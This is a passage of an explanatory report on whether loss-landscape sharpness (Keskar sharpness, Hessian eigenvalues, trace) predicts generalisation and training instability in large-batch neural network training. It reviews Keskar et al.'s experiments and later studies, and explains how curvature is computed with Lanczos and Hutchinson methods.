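# Loss-landscape sharpness as a predictor of generalisation and training instability in large-batch neural network training

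## Background: training loss, batch size and curvature

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that give good answers on a set of examples, and the *training loss* is the average error on those examples. People picture the loss as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a place and the loss is the height of the ground there. *Sharpness* refers to measures of how fast the ground rises around a place. A minimum is a place where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby. It is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they barely raise it.

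Interest in sharpness grew out of efforts to train networks faster. Engineers can shorten training by using a large batch of examples for each update, but Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, reported that large-batch training tends to end in sharper minima and produce networks that do worse on new examples. Researchers have since used sharpness to predict how well a finished network will do on new data and to tell whether training will stay stable.

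### Gradient descent and its mini-batch form

The loss on example i is ℓᵢ(w), where w is the network's weights. With n training examples, the training loss is L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w). The loss for one example is usually a smooth function that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Training minimises this loss instead of directly maximising accuracy, the share of right answers, because accuracy changes in jumps and so has no slope to follow.

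The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights a little way against it, over and over:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The number η is the *learning rate*. If the slope for some weight is 3 and η is 0.1, the update lowers that weight by 0.3.

Computing ∇L exactly means going through the whole training set for a single update. In practice engineers use mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random handful of B examples, the *batch*, and draws a new batch for the next update:

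w ← w − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), with the sum over the examples in the batch

One pass through the training set is an *epoch*. With 50,000 examples, an epoch contains 1,000 updates at a batch size of 50 and 10 at a batch size of 5,000. Raising the batch size while keeping the number of epochs the same therefore cuts the number of updates, here by a factor of 100.

Most training in practice uses a refinement of this rule. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one, and the optimiser Adam also gives each weight its own step size. These methods still use the training examples only through batch gradients, so "batch size" means the same thing for all of them.

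### What a larger batch changes

A batch gradient is an estimate of the true gradient, and it becomes more accurate as the batch size B grows. If examples are drawn independently, the batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, and its variance is the variance of single-example gradients divided by B (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*). The typical error is therefore proportional to 1/√B, so making the batch four times as large halves the error.

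Suppose the true slope for one weight is 1, and the slopes for single examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. A batch of 100 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the slope itself, so about one update in six moves the weight the wrong way. With a batch of 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the direction is practically always right. A batch of a million reduces it to 0.01, but takes a hundred times as much computation for almost no benefit.

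McCandlish and his co-authors measure this turning point with the gradient noise scale, N. In its simple form, N is the variance in the gradient between examples divided by the squared size of the gradient, which is 100 in the example above. Under a local approximation of the loss, and with the best learning rate for each batch size, one update makes 1/(1 + N/B) of the progress that a noise-free update would make. That is half at B = 100 and 99% at B = 10,000. The best learning rate grows with B by the same factor, so comparing two batch sizes at one fixed learning rate will probably put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

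The reason for using large batches is to put more processors to work on each update, since the updates themselves must happen one after another, each starting from the weights the last one left. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes data parallelism as spreading the examples of a batch over many processors, which compute their shares of the gradient at the same time and then pool them. If communication between the processors takes little time, an update on a large batch takes about as long as an update on a small one, and training time depends only on the number of updates.

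There is no agreed threshold for a "large" batch. Keskar and colleagues give 32 to 512 examples as the usual small-batch range, while McCandlish and colleagues mention batches of thousands for image recognition and of more than a million time steps for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2.

### Curvature, the Hessian and the top eigenvalue

You can estimate how a tiny move changes the loss from the slope alone. For a larger move you also need the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In the simplest case, there is one weight x and the loss is ½λx². The minimum is at x = 0, and the curvature is the second derivative of the loss, λ. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 when λ = 1 and by 0.5 when λ = 100.

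With many weights the second derivatives form a matrix, the *Hessian* H. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Close to any point w, a small move d changes the loss approximately as follows:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ½ dᵀHd

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term is left. The eigenvectors of H are a set of perpendicular directions. Along each one, the loss behaves like the one-weight bowl, with its own value of λ, called an eigenvalue. These directions seldom line up with single weights. For example, the loss ½(x + y)² stays the same if x rises and y falls by the same amount, so the eigenvalue along that direction is 0. If x and y rise together by the same amount, the loss climbs, with an eigenvalue of 2.

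The *top eigenvalue*, λmax, is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most sharply. Near a minimum, under the quadratic approximation, a step of a given length raises the loss most in this direction. λmax does not measure curvature in the other directions, so a network with one steep direction and a million flat ones can have the same λmax as a network that is steep in every direction.

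Curvature, batch size and learning rate meet in a formula that McCandlish and colleagues derive. For a single weight with slope g, curvature λ and variance σ² between examples, the average change in the loss over one SGD update is

−ηg² + ½λη²(g² + σ²/B)

The first term is the decrease in loss from moving downhill. The second is the increase from stepping too far or in the wrong direction, which grows with the curvature and shrinks as the batch size increases. With the earlier values (g = 1, σ = 10, B = 100) and η = 0.1, an update lowers the loss by 0.09 on average where λ = 1, but raises it by 0.9 where λ = 100.

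"Sharpness" often means λmax, but not always. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) points out that flatness has slightly different meanings in different works. Some of the disagreements in this field come from these differences.

### Two things to predict

The first use of sharpness is to estimate a trained network's *test accuracy* from the sharpness at its final weights. Test accuracy is the share of right answers on examples not used in training, and a network that does well on such examples *generalises*.

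Instability occurs during training. In the worst case the run diverges, meaning the loss grows until the computer can no longer represent the numbers. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) count a run as divergent when the loss becomes NaN ("not a number"). In milder cases the weights swing back and forth across a steep valley, or the loss jumps suddenly (a *loss spike*) and then recovers. Instability depends on curvature relative to the learning rate. On a bowl-shaped loss, plain gradient descent overshoots by growing amounts once the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a region that destabilises training at one learning rate can be harmless at a smaller one. Test accuracy does not depend directly on the learning rate, because a trained network's answers depend on its weights, whatever learning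 rate produced them.

Evidence that sharpness predicts training instability therefore does little to show that it predicts generalisation, or vice versa, and some researchers explicitly separate the two. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use "sharpness" strictly for λmax and add in a footnote that they do not claim that it is connected to generalisation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) treat curvature as a diagnostic for instability but call its link with generalisation questionable.

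### Why a flat minimum might generalise

The loss on new data has a slightly different landscape from the training loss, which is a common explanation for why the shape of the training loss might affect performance on new examples. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, a survey by He, Xue and colleagues (2021), repeats this explanation. If the new landscape has the same shape but is shifted by 0.1, the trained network sits 0.1 from the new minimum. Its loss is then higher by 0.005 if λ = 1 and by 0.5 if λ = 100. This assumes that the shift is equally large in both cases. If the sharper landscape shifted by only 0.01, its loss would also be higher by 0.005.

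In the older, information-based argument, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings with nearly the same small error, and considers how many bits are needed to describe such a network.

We can draw a box around the trained weights, with one side per weight. Half the length of each side is Δ, the distance by which that weight may be off while the network's outputs stay nearly the same, even if all the other weights are off by their own permitted amounts. To describe a weight, we start from the range of values it could take and halve it repeatedly, each time recording which half contains the weight, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. Each halving takes one bit. If a weight may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, four or five bits are enough when Δ is 0.1, and seven or eight when Δ is 0.01. Up to a constant,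 the total description length is the sum of −log Δ over all the weights, so a larger box means a shorter description.

In the one-weight bowl, Δ follows from the curvature and the allowed rise in loss. If the loss may rise by 0.005, the weight can move by 0.1 when λ = 1 and by 0.01 when λ = 100, so specifying the weight takes about 3.3 more bits in the sharper bowl. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the curvature, and every direction adds to the total. Flatness in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's sense therefore depends on the whole box, not on λmax alone.

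The last step is the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the bits for both the model and its errors. There are at most 2ᵏ different descriptions of k bits, so if a short one fits many examples, luck is an unlikely explanation and the model has probably found a real regularity. A model with a very long description can also store accidental details of its training set. The idea of counting the bits in a network's weights is not new. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) finds related ideas in a 1993 paper by Hinton and Van Camp.

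*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, an earlier and shorter paper by the same two researchers, defined the box by letting a weight move as long as the training error stayed below a fixed limit. The 1997 box instead limits changes in the network's outputs, which is stricter because two networks can have the same average error and still give different outputs.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument linking flatness to generalisation assumes that the functions people want networks to learn tend to be simple. They acknowledge that if all target functions were equally likely, no method could be expected to beat one that only lowers the training error. They choose a prior over functions under which the most probable network is a flat one, so part of the conclusion is already in the premise. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* also objects to the strong approximations in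 the proof, including the assumption that the set of possible functions is discrete. The argument therefore gives good reason to look for a link between flatness and generalisation, but only weak reason to be confident of finding one in a particular network.

### Two meanings of "generalization gap"

The phrase "generalization gap" has two meanings in this literature. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, use it for a single network's error on new data minus its error on the training data. Keskar and colleagues and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) use it for the drop in test accuracy between a small-batch network and a large-batch one.

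Large-batch training can lower test accuracy without changing the difference between training and test error. Suppose a small-batch network classifies 100% of its training examples and 90% of its test examples correctly, while a large-batch network classifies 97% and 87% correctly. The difference is 10 points for both networks, but the large-batch network's test accuracy is 3 points lower. In this report, *large-batch gap* means the drop in test accuracy from small-batch to large-batch training. The other quantity is always called "the difference between training and test error".

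### Predictors and causes

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why sharper networks might have lower test accuracy. A training choice such as the batch size may change the sharpness, which then changes the accuracy. Or the batch size may change both separately, with the sharpness having no effect on accuracy. A scatter plot of sharpness against accuracy can look the same either way, but flattening the minimum by any available means would help only under the first explanation. Batch size is especially awkward to vary here because it also affects the gradient noise, the number of updates per epoch and the best learning rate.

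*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a predictor that is not a cause. A support vector machine is a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, using the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a set margin. It needs large weights if the classes lie close together, so the size of the weights reflects how hard the problem is, and one can use it to prove an upper bound on the error. But multiplying all the weights by ten after training leaves every prediction unchanged.

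A predictor of this kind can still be useful, as long as nobody changes whatever links it to the outcome. But anyone with spare labelled data can measure test accuracy directly, and much more reliably than through sharpness. People want to use sharpness to understand why networks generalise and which changes to training will help, so the correlation has to hold when training is deliberately changed. The causal case starts out stronger for instability, because on an exactly quadratic loss the curvature and learning rate together determine whether the updates grow or shrink. However, a real network's loss may not be close enough to quadratic for this to apply.

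## The original comparison of small and large batches

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with small batches and again with large ones. On all six, the large batch gave lower test accuracy and a much sharper solution. They attributed the lower accuracy to the sharpness. But they had deliberately changed only the batch size, and some results in their own appendix do not fit that explanation well.

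### Six networks and two batch sizes

Two of the networks, F1 and F2, are fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. F1 classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and F2 sorts speech data from the TIMIT dataset into 1,973 classes. The other four are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image. C1 and C2 sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and C2 is deeper than C1. C3 and C4 have the same architectures as C1 and C2, but with 100 outputs, one for each class in CIFAR-100.

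Keskar and colleagues used a small batch of 256 examples in every experiment. Their large batch was 10% of the training set, or 5,000 examples for the CIFAR datasets, 6,000 for MNIST and about 72,000 for TIMIT. They used the Adam optimiser for both and ran each configuration five times from different random weights. Other optimisers gave similar results with the large batch. Each run continued until the loss stopped improving, however many epochs that took.

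Test accuracy fell most between small and large batches on C4, from 63.08% to 57.81%, and least on F1, from 98.03% to 97.81%. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had learned their training examples about as well as the small-batch ones. Test accuracy in the large-batch runs also did not peak and then decline, the usual sign of overfitting, so stopping them earlier would not have helped.

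Keskar and colleagues do not give the learning rates. This omission matters because a rate that suits the small batch would put the large one at a disadvantage.

### Scoring sharpness with a box

They considered the eigenvalues of the Hessian too expensive to compute, so they searched for the highest loss close to the trained weights instead. In their measure, *Keskar sharpness*, each weight wᵢ may move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1) in either direction, where ε is a small number such as 0.001. These limits form a box around the solution. If L(w) is the training loss at the solution and Lmax is the highest loss in the box, the score is

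100 × (Lmax − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

Suppose a network has a single weight equal to 1, its loss at the minimum is zero, and the curvature there is 10,000. With ε = 0.001, the weight can move by up to 0.002. The loss then rises by at most ½ × 10,000 × 0.002² = 0.02, which gives a sharpness score of 2.

If a million weights close to zero each move by 0.001, the weight vector moves a distance of 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. A curvature of only 10 in that direction raises the loss by 5, for a score of 500. A high score can therefore come from extremely high curvature in one weight or from moderate curvature in a direction that involves many weights.

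Because nobody can find the exact highest point in a box with so many dimensions, Keskar and colleagues approximated it with ten iterations of L-BFGS-B, a search method that estimates curvature from successive gradients and stays within set limits. The search may stop short of the highest point, so the scores are lower bounds on the true values.

Because the loss might be high only in a tiny part of the box, they also repeated the search using only combinations of 100 random directions. If the matrix A has these directions as its columns, this search maximises L(w + Az), where z is a list of 100 numbers. Each zᵢ can be at most ε(|(A⁺w)ᵢ| + 1) in absolute value, where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A and A⁺w gives the coordinates of the weights in terms of the random directions. In both versions, rescaling a network's weights can change its score without changing its predictions.

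### Sharper solutions on every network

The table gives average test accuracy and Keskar sharpness over the whole weight space, with ε = 0.001.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| F2 | TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
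| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch solutions score between 9 and 220 times higher than the small-batch ones. In the random subspaces the ratio is between 12 and 84. If C1's training loss is close to zero, a score of 707 means the loss can rise by about 7 inside the box. A network that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3, so tiny changes to the weights can give the large-batch network a much higher loss than guessing would.

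You cannot infer the size of the drop in accuracy from the sharpness score alone. F1 became about 170 times sharper and lost 0.22 points of accuracy, while C3 became 9 times sharper and lost 3.13 points. These are different networks on different datasets, so the comparison is rough.

For each network, Keskar and colleagues also picked one small-batch solution and one large-batch solution at random and plotted the training and test loss along the straight line through them, at points between and beyond the two. The loss rose much more steeply around the large-batch solution, both on this line and on a curved path between the two solutions. But each plot shows only one path through a space with a huge number of directions.

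Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss near the large-batch solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, which they put at about 5% of the dimensions. In a network with a million weights, that would be 50,000 directions.

### What the comparison can show about cause

Keskar and colleagues write that large-batch training generalises poorly "due to" its tendency to end in sharp minima. Elsewhere they say only that the generalisation gap is correlated with sharpness, and this weaker wording fits their experiment better. Raising the batch size from 256 to 5,000 examples also reduces the gradient noise and cuts the updates per epoch from about 195 to 10, and either change could have lowered the accuracy by itself.

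Others have found the same pattern when varying the batch size. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volume of the region around a trained network's weights where the training loss stays low. They did this by moving the weights in random directions until the loss passed a threshold. A sharp minimum has a small volume. On MNIST, larger batches led to smaller volumes and lower test accuracy. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, Balsubramani (2026) found on two networks that both sharpness and the gap between training and test performance grow with batch size.

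The pattern changes when something other than batch size varies. Fan and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting weights on the same data. The link between volume and test accuracy was noisy, and its strength depended on the problem and the size of the training set.

They also varied the amount of training data, which reversed the link between flatness and test accuracy. They compared networks trained on 60 MNIST examples with networks trained on all 60,000, measuring both on the loss over the 60 examples. The networks trained on more data sat in smaller, sharper regions of this landscape but reached 97.7% test accuracy, against 67.5% for the others. A flatter solution is therefore not always better, even on the same training loss. This does not refute the idea that flatter solutions are better when the data stay the same, because more data gives a network more information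 about the task.

### The gradient-noise explanation

Keskar and colleagues considered four possible reasons why large-batch training generalises worse: overfitting, attraction to saddle points (places where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some direction), settling too close to the starting weights, and ending in a different kind of minimum. They argued that their data supported the last two, and proposed that gradient noise explains both. In their account, the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they reach one flat enough to hold them. Large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this, so the weights stay in a sharp basin near where they started.

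A simple case shows this interaction between curvature and noise. Suppose the weights are exactly at the bottom of a basin, where the true slope is zero. The next update still moves them, because the batch gradient is only an estimate. The formula from McCandlish and colleagues then gives an average rise in loss of ½λη²σ²/B per update, where λ is the curvature and σ² is the variance between examples. For σ = 10, η = 0.1 and B = 100, the rise is 0.005 in a flat basin with λ = 1, and 0.5 in a sharp basin with λ = 100. With B = 10,000, the rise in the sharp basin is only 0.005. Training with small batches is therefore much more likely to leave a sharp basin than training with large batches at the same learning rate.

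Keskar and colleagues trained F2 and C1 for 100 epochs at a range of batch sizes and found a threshold for each, about 15,000 for F2 and 500 for C1, beyond which test accuracy dropped sharply. They argue that above the threshold there is too little noise to push the weights out of the first basin. But the number of epochs was fixed, so larger batches also meant fewer updates. C1 received about 10,000 updates at a batch size of 500 and only 1,000 at 5,000. Sharpness did not change in step with accuracy. It rose much more slowly around the threshold, where accuracy began to fall, than at smaller batch sizes.

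The small-batch solutions also lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as the large-batch ones. This fits the idea that noise helps the optimiser explore, although a run may also travel further simply because it makes more updates. During training, the sharpness of small-batch and large-batch runs was similar while the loss was high. As the loss fell, sharpness climbed rapidly in the large-batch runs but stayed fairly level and then declined in the small-batch runs. Keskar and colleagues plotted this for one run of each kind on F2 and C1.

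In their most direct test, Keskar et al. trained a network with a batch size of 256 for 100 epochs and saved the weights after every epoch. They then started a 100-epoch large-batch run from each saved set of weights. Starting after only a few small-batch epochs did not help, and the solutions stayed sharp. After enough small-batch epochs, the large-batch runs reached higher test accuracy and lower sharpness. They suggested that the small-batch training had by then found a flat basin, and the large-batch run descended into it. Another possibility is that weights from late in a small-batch run already do well on the test set, and the large-batch run changes them little.

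They measured accuracy, sharpness and distance, but inferred that small-batch runs escape sharp basins. They did not measure the gradient noise, observe a run leaving a basin, or add noise to a large-batch gradient to see whether accuracy recovered.

Later work with a similar design gives better evidence that noise leads to flatter solutions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained networks on MNIST with small-batch SGD and switched to full-batch gradient descent at various points. Full-batch descent has no noise, so each run should settle into whichever valley it is already in. They measured flatness from the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Runs that switched later ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss, up to a point after which all runs made nearly the same errors on the test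 set. The authors call this point freezing, because the weights no longer move between valleys. Higher learning rates and smaller batches delayed freezing and led to flatter solutions on average. But test accuracy varied little between settings, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that noise leads to flatness than that flatness improves accuracy.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) also disputes the first step. It studies a deep linear network, a chain of matrices that multiply the input, trained on noisy labels. Doubling one matrix and halving the next changes the sharpness but not the output, so equally good solutions can differ in sharpness. SGD approximately minimises the training loss plus a small penalty on the squared size of the batch gradients. Xu and colleagues solved for the solutions that minimise this sum and found that they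 are the ones with the smallest gradient fluctuations.

Whether these solutions are flat depends on how evenly label noise is spread across the outputs. If the noise is equally strong in every output, the fluctuations in a two-layer network are proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and SGD converges to the flattest solution. If some outputs are noisier than others, the fluctuations depend more on the weights behind the noisier outputs. The balance SGD reaches between the weight matrices is then no longer the flattest, and the solution can be much sharper than necessary. Xu and colleagues also found that sharpness grew as label noise became more uneven in nonlinear networks, including small transformers. Gradient noise therefore does not always drive weights out of sharp basins.

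### Closing the gap while sharpness stays high

In an appendix, Keskar and colleagues tried to improve large-batch training, first with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. For both batch sizes, they used horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to a fifth of the image size. On C2, the large batch then reached 90.26% test accuracy, against 89.82% for the small batch. On C4, it reached 65.88%, against 63.05%. It stayed behind by 1.1 points on C1 and 1.5 points on C3, about half the original gaps or less.

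Augmentation reduced both sharpness and the gap, but the large-batch solutions for C2 and C4 remained sharp. Their sharpness scores fell from 925 to 469 and from 422 to 271, while the scores for C1 and C3 fell by more than half. Supporters of the sharpness explanation could cite these reductions, but they would still have to explain how such sharp solutions could match or beat the small-batch ones.

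*Conservative training* is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Ordinary training takes one step per batch. Conservative training is meant to make better use of each batch by approximately minimising its loss plus (μ/2)‖w − wₖ‖², a penalty for moving away from the current weights wₖ. Keskar and colleagues set μ to 0.001 and used three Adam steps per batch for this minimisation. The table compares their large-batch results with and without conservative training.

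| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, conservative | Accuracy, small batch | Sharpness, ordinary | Sharpness, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.81% | 98.12% | 98.03% | 205 | 232 |
| F2 | 59.45% | 61.94% | 64.02% | 311 | 928 |
| C1 | 77.26% | 78.41% | 80.04% | 707 | 520 |
| C2 | 87.26% | 88.50% | 89.24% | 925 | 632 |
| C3 | 46.45% | 45.98% | 49.58% | 259 | 338 |
| C4 | 57.81% | 62.51% | 63.08% | 422 | 355 |

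On C4, conservative training removed almost the whole large-batch gap, while sharpness fell by only a sixth. On F2, accuracy rose by 2.5 points even though sharpness tripled. If sharpness were the main cause of the gap, accuracy on F2 should have fallen, unless another effect outweighed the increase in sharpness. The number of weight updates may be one such effect, since conservative training makes three for every batch.

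Keskar and colleagues concluded that these methods do not correct the problem, because the solutions remain relatively sharp. This conclusion treats sharpness itself as the problem. Judged on accuracy alone, conservative training came within a percentage point of the small-batch result, or beat it, on three of the six networks. Later papers, such as *Train longer, generalize better*, retuned large-batch training itself.

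Two further methods, adversarial training and stability training, did not improve test accuracy and left sharpness about the same. Adversarial training adds inputs altered slightly to raise the loss, and stability training also aims to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Keskar and colleagues also suggested minimising the highest loss within a small distance of the weights, but thought each step would take too much computation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) later made this idea practical with an approximation that takes less computation.

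### Measuring eigenvalues instead

In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), Yao, Gholami and colleagues repeated the comparison using the top eigenvalue, λmax, instead of the box score. A large network's Hessian is too big to write out, since a million weights would need a trillion entries, but a computer can multiply it by a given vector in about the time it takes to compute a few gradients. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian. The direction of greatest curvature comes to dominate, and the factor by which the vector grows each time approaches λmax. Yao and colleagues used this method to find the 20 largest eigenvalues.

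They trained most networks until the loss reached 0.001 or less, under the same conditions for every batch size. These results are for a CIFAR-10 network with nearly the same layers as Keskar and colleagues' C1.

| Batch size | λmax of the training loss | Test accuracy | Test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.68% | 30.38% |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.32% | 32.59% |
| 128 | 1.33 | 78.84% | 25.20% |
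| 256 | 3.34 | 78.54% | 19.99% |
| 512 | 16.88 | 79.25% | 12.94% |
| 1,024 | 51.67 | 78.50% | 8.40% |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.31% | 3.77% |

Curvature also increases with batch size when measured by λmax and the other 19 eigenvalues, so the increase is not an artefact of the box score. The link between curvature and accuracy is much weaker. Between batch sizes of 16 and 512, λmax grew 26-fold and test accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Between 16 and 2,048, λmax grew 125-fold and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. A second CIFAR-10 network was also most accurate at a batch size of 512.

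The results on other datasets look more like the original ones. On CIFAR-100, the λmax of ResNet-18, a larger network, rose from 0.022 at a batch size of 64 to 1.09 at 256, while accuracy fell from 70.81% to 68.6%. On MNIST, λmax rose from 0.49 at a batch size of 64 to 44.3 at 2,048, but accuracy fell only from 99.21% to 98.99%. Yao and colleagues write that they do not know whether λmax and ordinary test accuracy are related there.

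They also tracked the gradient and λmax during training, and concluded that large-batch runs do not get stuck at saddle points. This argues against one of the four explanations Keskar and colleagues had considered. The evidence is incomplete, because the loss can still curve gently downwards in some direction even when the 20 largest eigenvalues are all positive.

The last column of the table shows how the networks perform when an attacker changes every input value by up to 0.02 in the direction that raises the loss. The networks trained with the largest batches, which had the highest λmax, were by far the easiest to fool. Yao and colleagues point out that there is no general mathematical link between curvature with respect to the weights and sensitivity to the inputs, although both changed with batch size here.

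They then used adversarial training to reduce the curvature at a fixed batch size. The eigenvalues became noticeably smaller, but on a CIFAR-10 network the accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 79.46% to between 63.52% and 74.34%, depending on the attack used in training. Adversarial training also changes the examples a network learns from, so the lower curvature may not have caused the drop in accuracy. With very large batches, adversarial training raised accuracy, by only half a percentage point at a batch size of 8,000 but from 55.23% to 71.16% at 50,000, the full training set.

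## How sharpness is measured, and how rescaling changes it

Keskar sharpness and λmax both rose with batch size, but they measure different things, and researchers also use several other measures. Most of these measures have the weakness that multiplying some of a network's weights by ten and dividing others by ten can make its minimum look far sharper without changing any of its outputs.

### Four common measures

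Sharpness can be measured by the Hessian's top eigenvalue, λmax, or by its trace, which sums all the eigenvalues and so reflects curvature in every direction.

Two more come from moving the weights and recording the loss. *Worst-case sharpness* is the largest rise within a distance ρ of the trained weights w:

max [L(w + d) − L(w)], over all moves d of length at most ρ

*Average-case sharpness* is the average of L(w + d) − L(w), where d changes each weight by a random amount with standard deviation ρ. Researchers sometimes compute the worst case separately on small groups of examples and average the results. This gives a higher score than computing it on all the examples together, because each group has its own worst direction.

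At a minimum and for small ρ, the worst-case rise is about ½ρ²λmax and the average rise is about ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that, away from a minimum, the worst-case rise depends mainly on the slope. The average rise still depends only on the curvature, because the effects of uphill and downhill moves cancel.

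Suppose a network has a million weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. The Hessian's λmax is 100 and its trace is about 10,100, so the steep direction makes up only 1% of the trace. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 in the steep direction raises the loss by 0.5, while moving them the same distance in a random direction raises it by about 0.00005 on average.

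### Computing curvature without writing out the Hessian

A computer finds Hv, the product of the Hessian H and a vector v, by calculating the gradient, taking its dot product with v, and differentiating the resulting number with respect to the weights.

A network with two weights, a and b, and loss ½(ab − 1)² has zero loss whenever ab = 1. The gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), and its dot product with v = (1, 1) is (ab − 1)(a + b). At a = b = 1, the partial derivatives of this dot product with respect to a and b are both 2. The Hessian H therefore satisfies Hv = (2, 2) = 2v, so v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.

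According to *Hessian Surgery* (2026), one Hessian-vector product takes two backpropagation passes (the computation that yields a gradient) and as much memory as one gradient. It took about five seconds on an Apple processor for 128 images and ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million weights.

Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by H, can be slow. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 90, each product shrinks the vector's component along the second eigenvector by only 10% relative to its component along the first, so reducing that ratio to 1% of its starting value takes 44 products. Power iteration also converges to the eigenvalue furthest from zero, which may be negative. For this reason, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of further training for language models, uses the Lanczos algorithm instead.

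Power iteration keeps only its latest vector, whereas Lanczos uses information from all of them. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1 and builds each new vector from the two before it:

βₖ₊₁qₖ₊₁ = Hqₖ − αₖqₖ − βₖqₖ₋₁, where αₖ = qₖ · Hqₖ

Here βₖ₊₁ is the number that gives qₖ₊₁ a length of 1. The α and β values fill a matrix whose largest eigenvalue approximates λmax. After 100 steps this matrix is only 100 by 100, so finding its eigenvalues takes almost no time. Rounding errors can create false copies of eigenvalues, called ghosts, unless the program keeps the vectors at right angles.

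A hundred Hessian-vector products take about as much computation as 200 gradients on the same data, so researchers rarely measure λmax at every update. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) measured it every 25 updates, and *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) every 256. Memory can also be a constraint. In the 2024 paper, training a network of two million weights took 14 GB, and estimating λmax on 32,000 images took about 70 GB.

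Lanczos still works for very large models. Granziol and Juarev (2026) applied it to language models with up to 100 billion weights in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. They approximated Hv by computing the gradient at w + εv and w − εv, subtracting, and dividing by 2ε. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. They estimated the typical error at about 10⁻⁵ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² with the 16-bit format bfloat16. On a model with 32 billion weights, computing Hv once over 64 text sequences took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs, so 100 Lanczos steps would take about 16 minutes. Critical sharpness, which Kalra and colleagues propose for large training runs, needs fewer than ten evaluations of the loss once the optimiser has chosen its update.

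The trace can also be estimated using only Hessian-vector products. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), a software package for such measurements, uses Hutchinson's method, which averages v · Hv over many vectors v filled with random +1s and −1s. In the two-weight example at a = b = 1, v · Hv is 4 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so the average is 2, which is the trace.

Measuring worst-case sharpness, like Keskar sharpness, requires searching for the highest nearby loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that 20 steps of gradient ascent were typically enough.

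### Rescaling a network without changing its answers

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Therefore, if you multiply all the weights leading into a layer of ReLUs by 10 and divide all the weights leading out by 10, the network gives the same answers.

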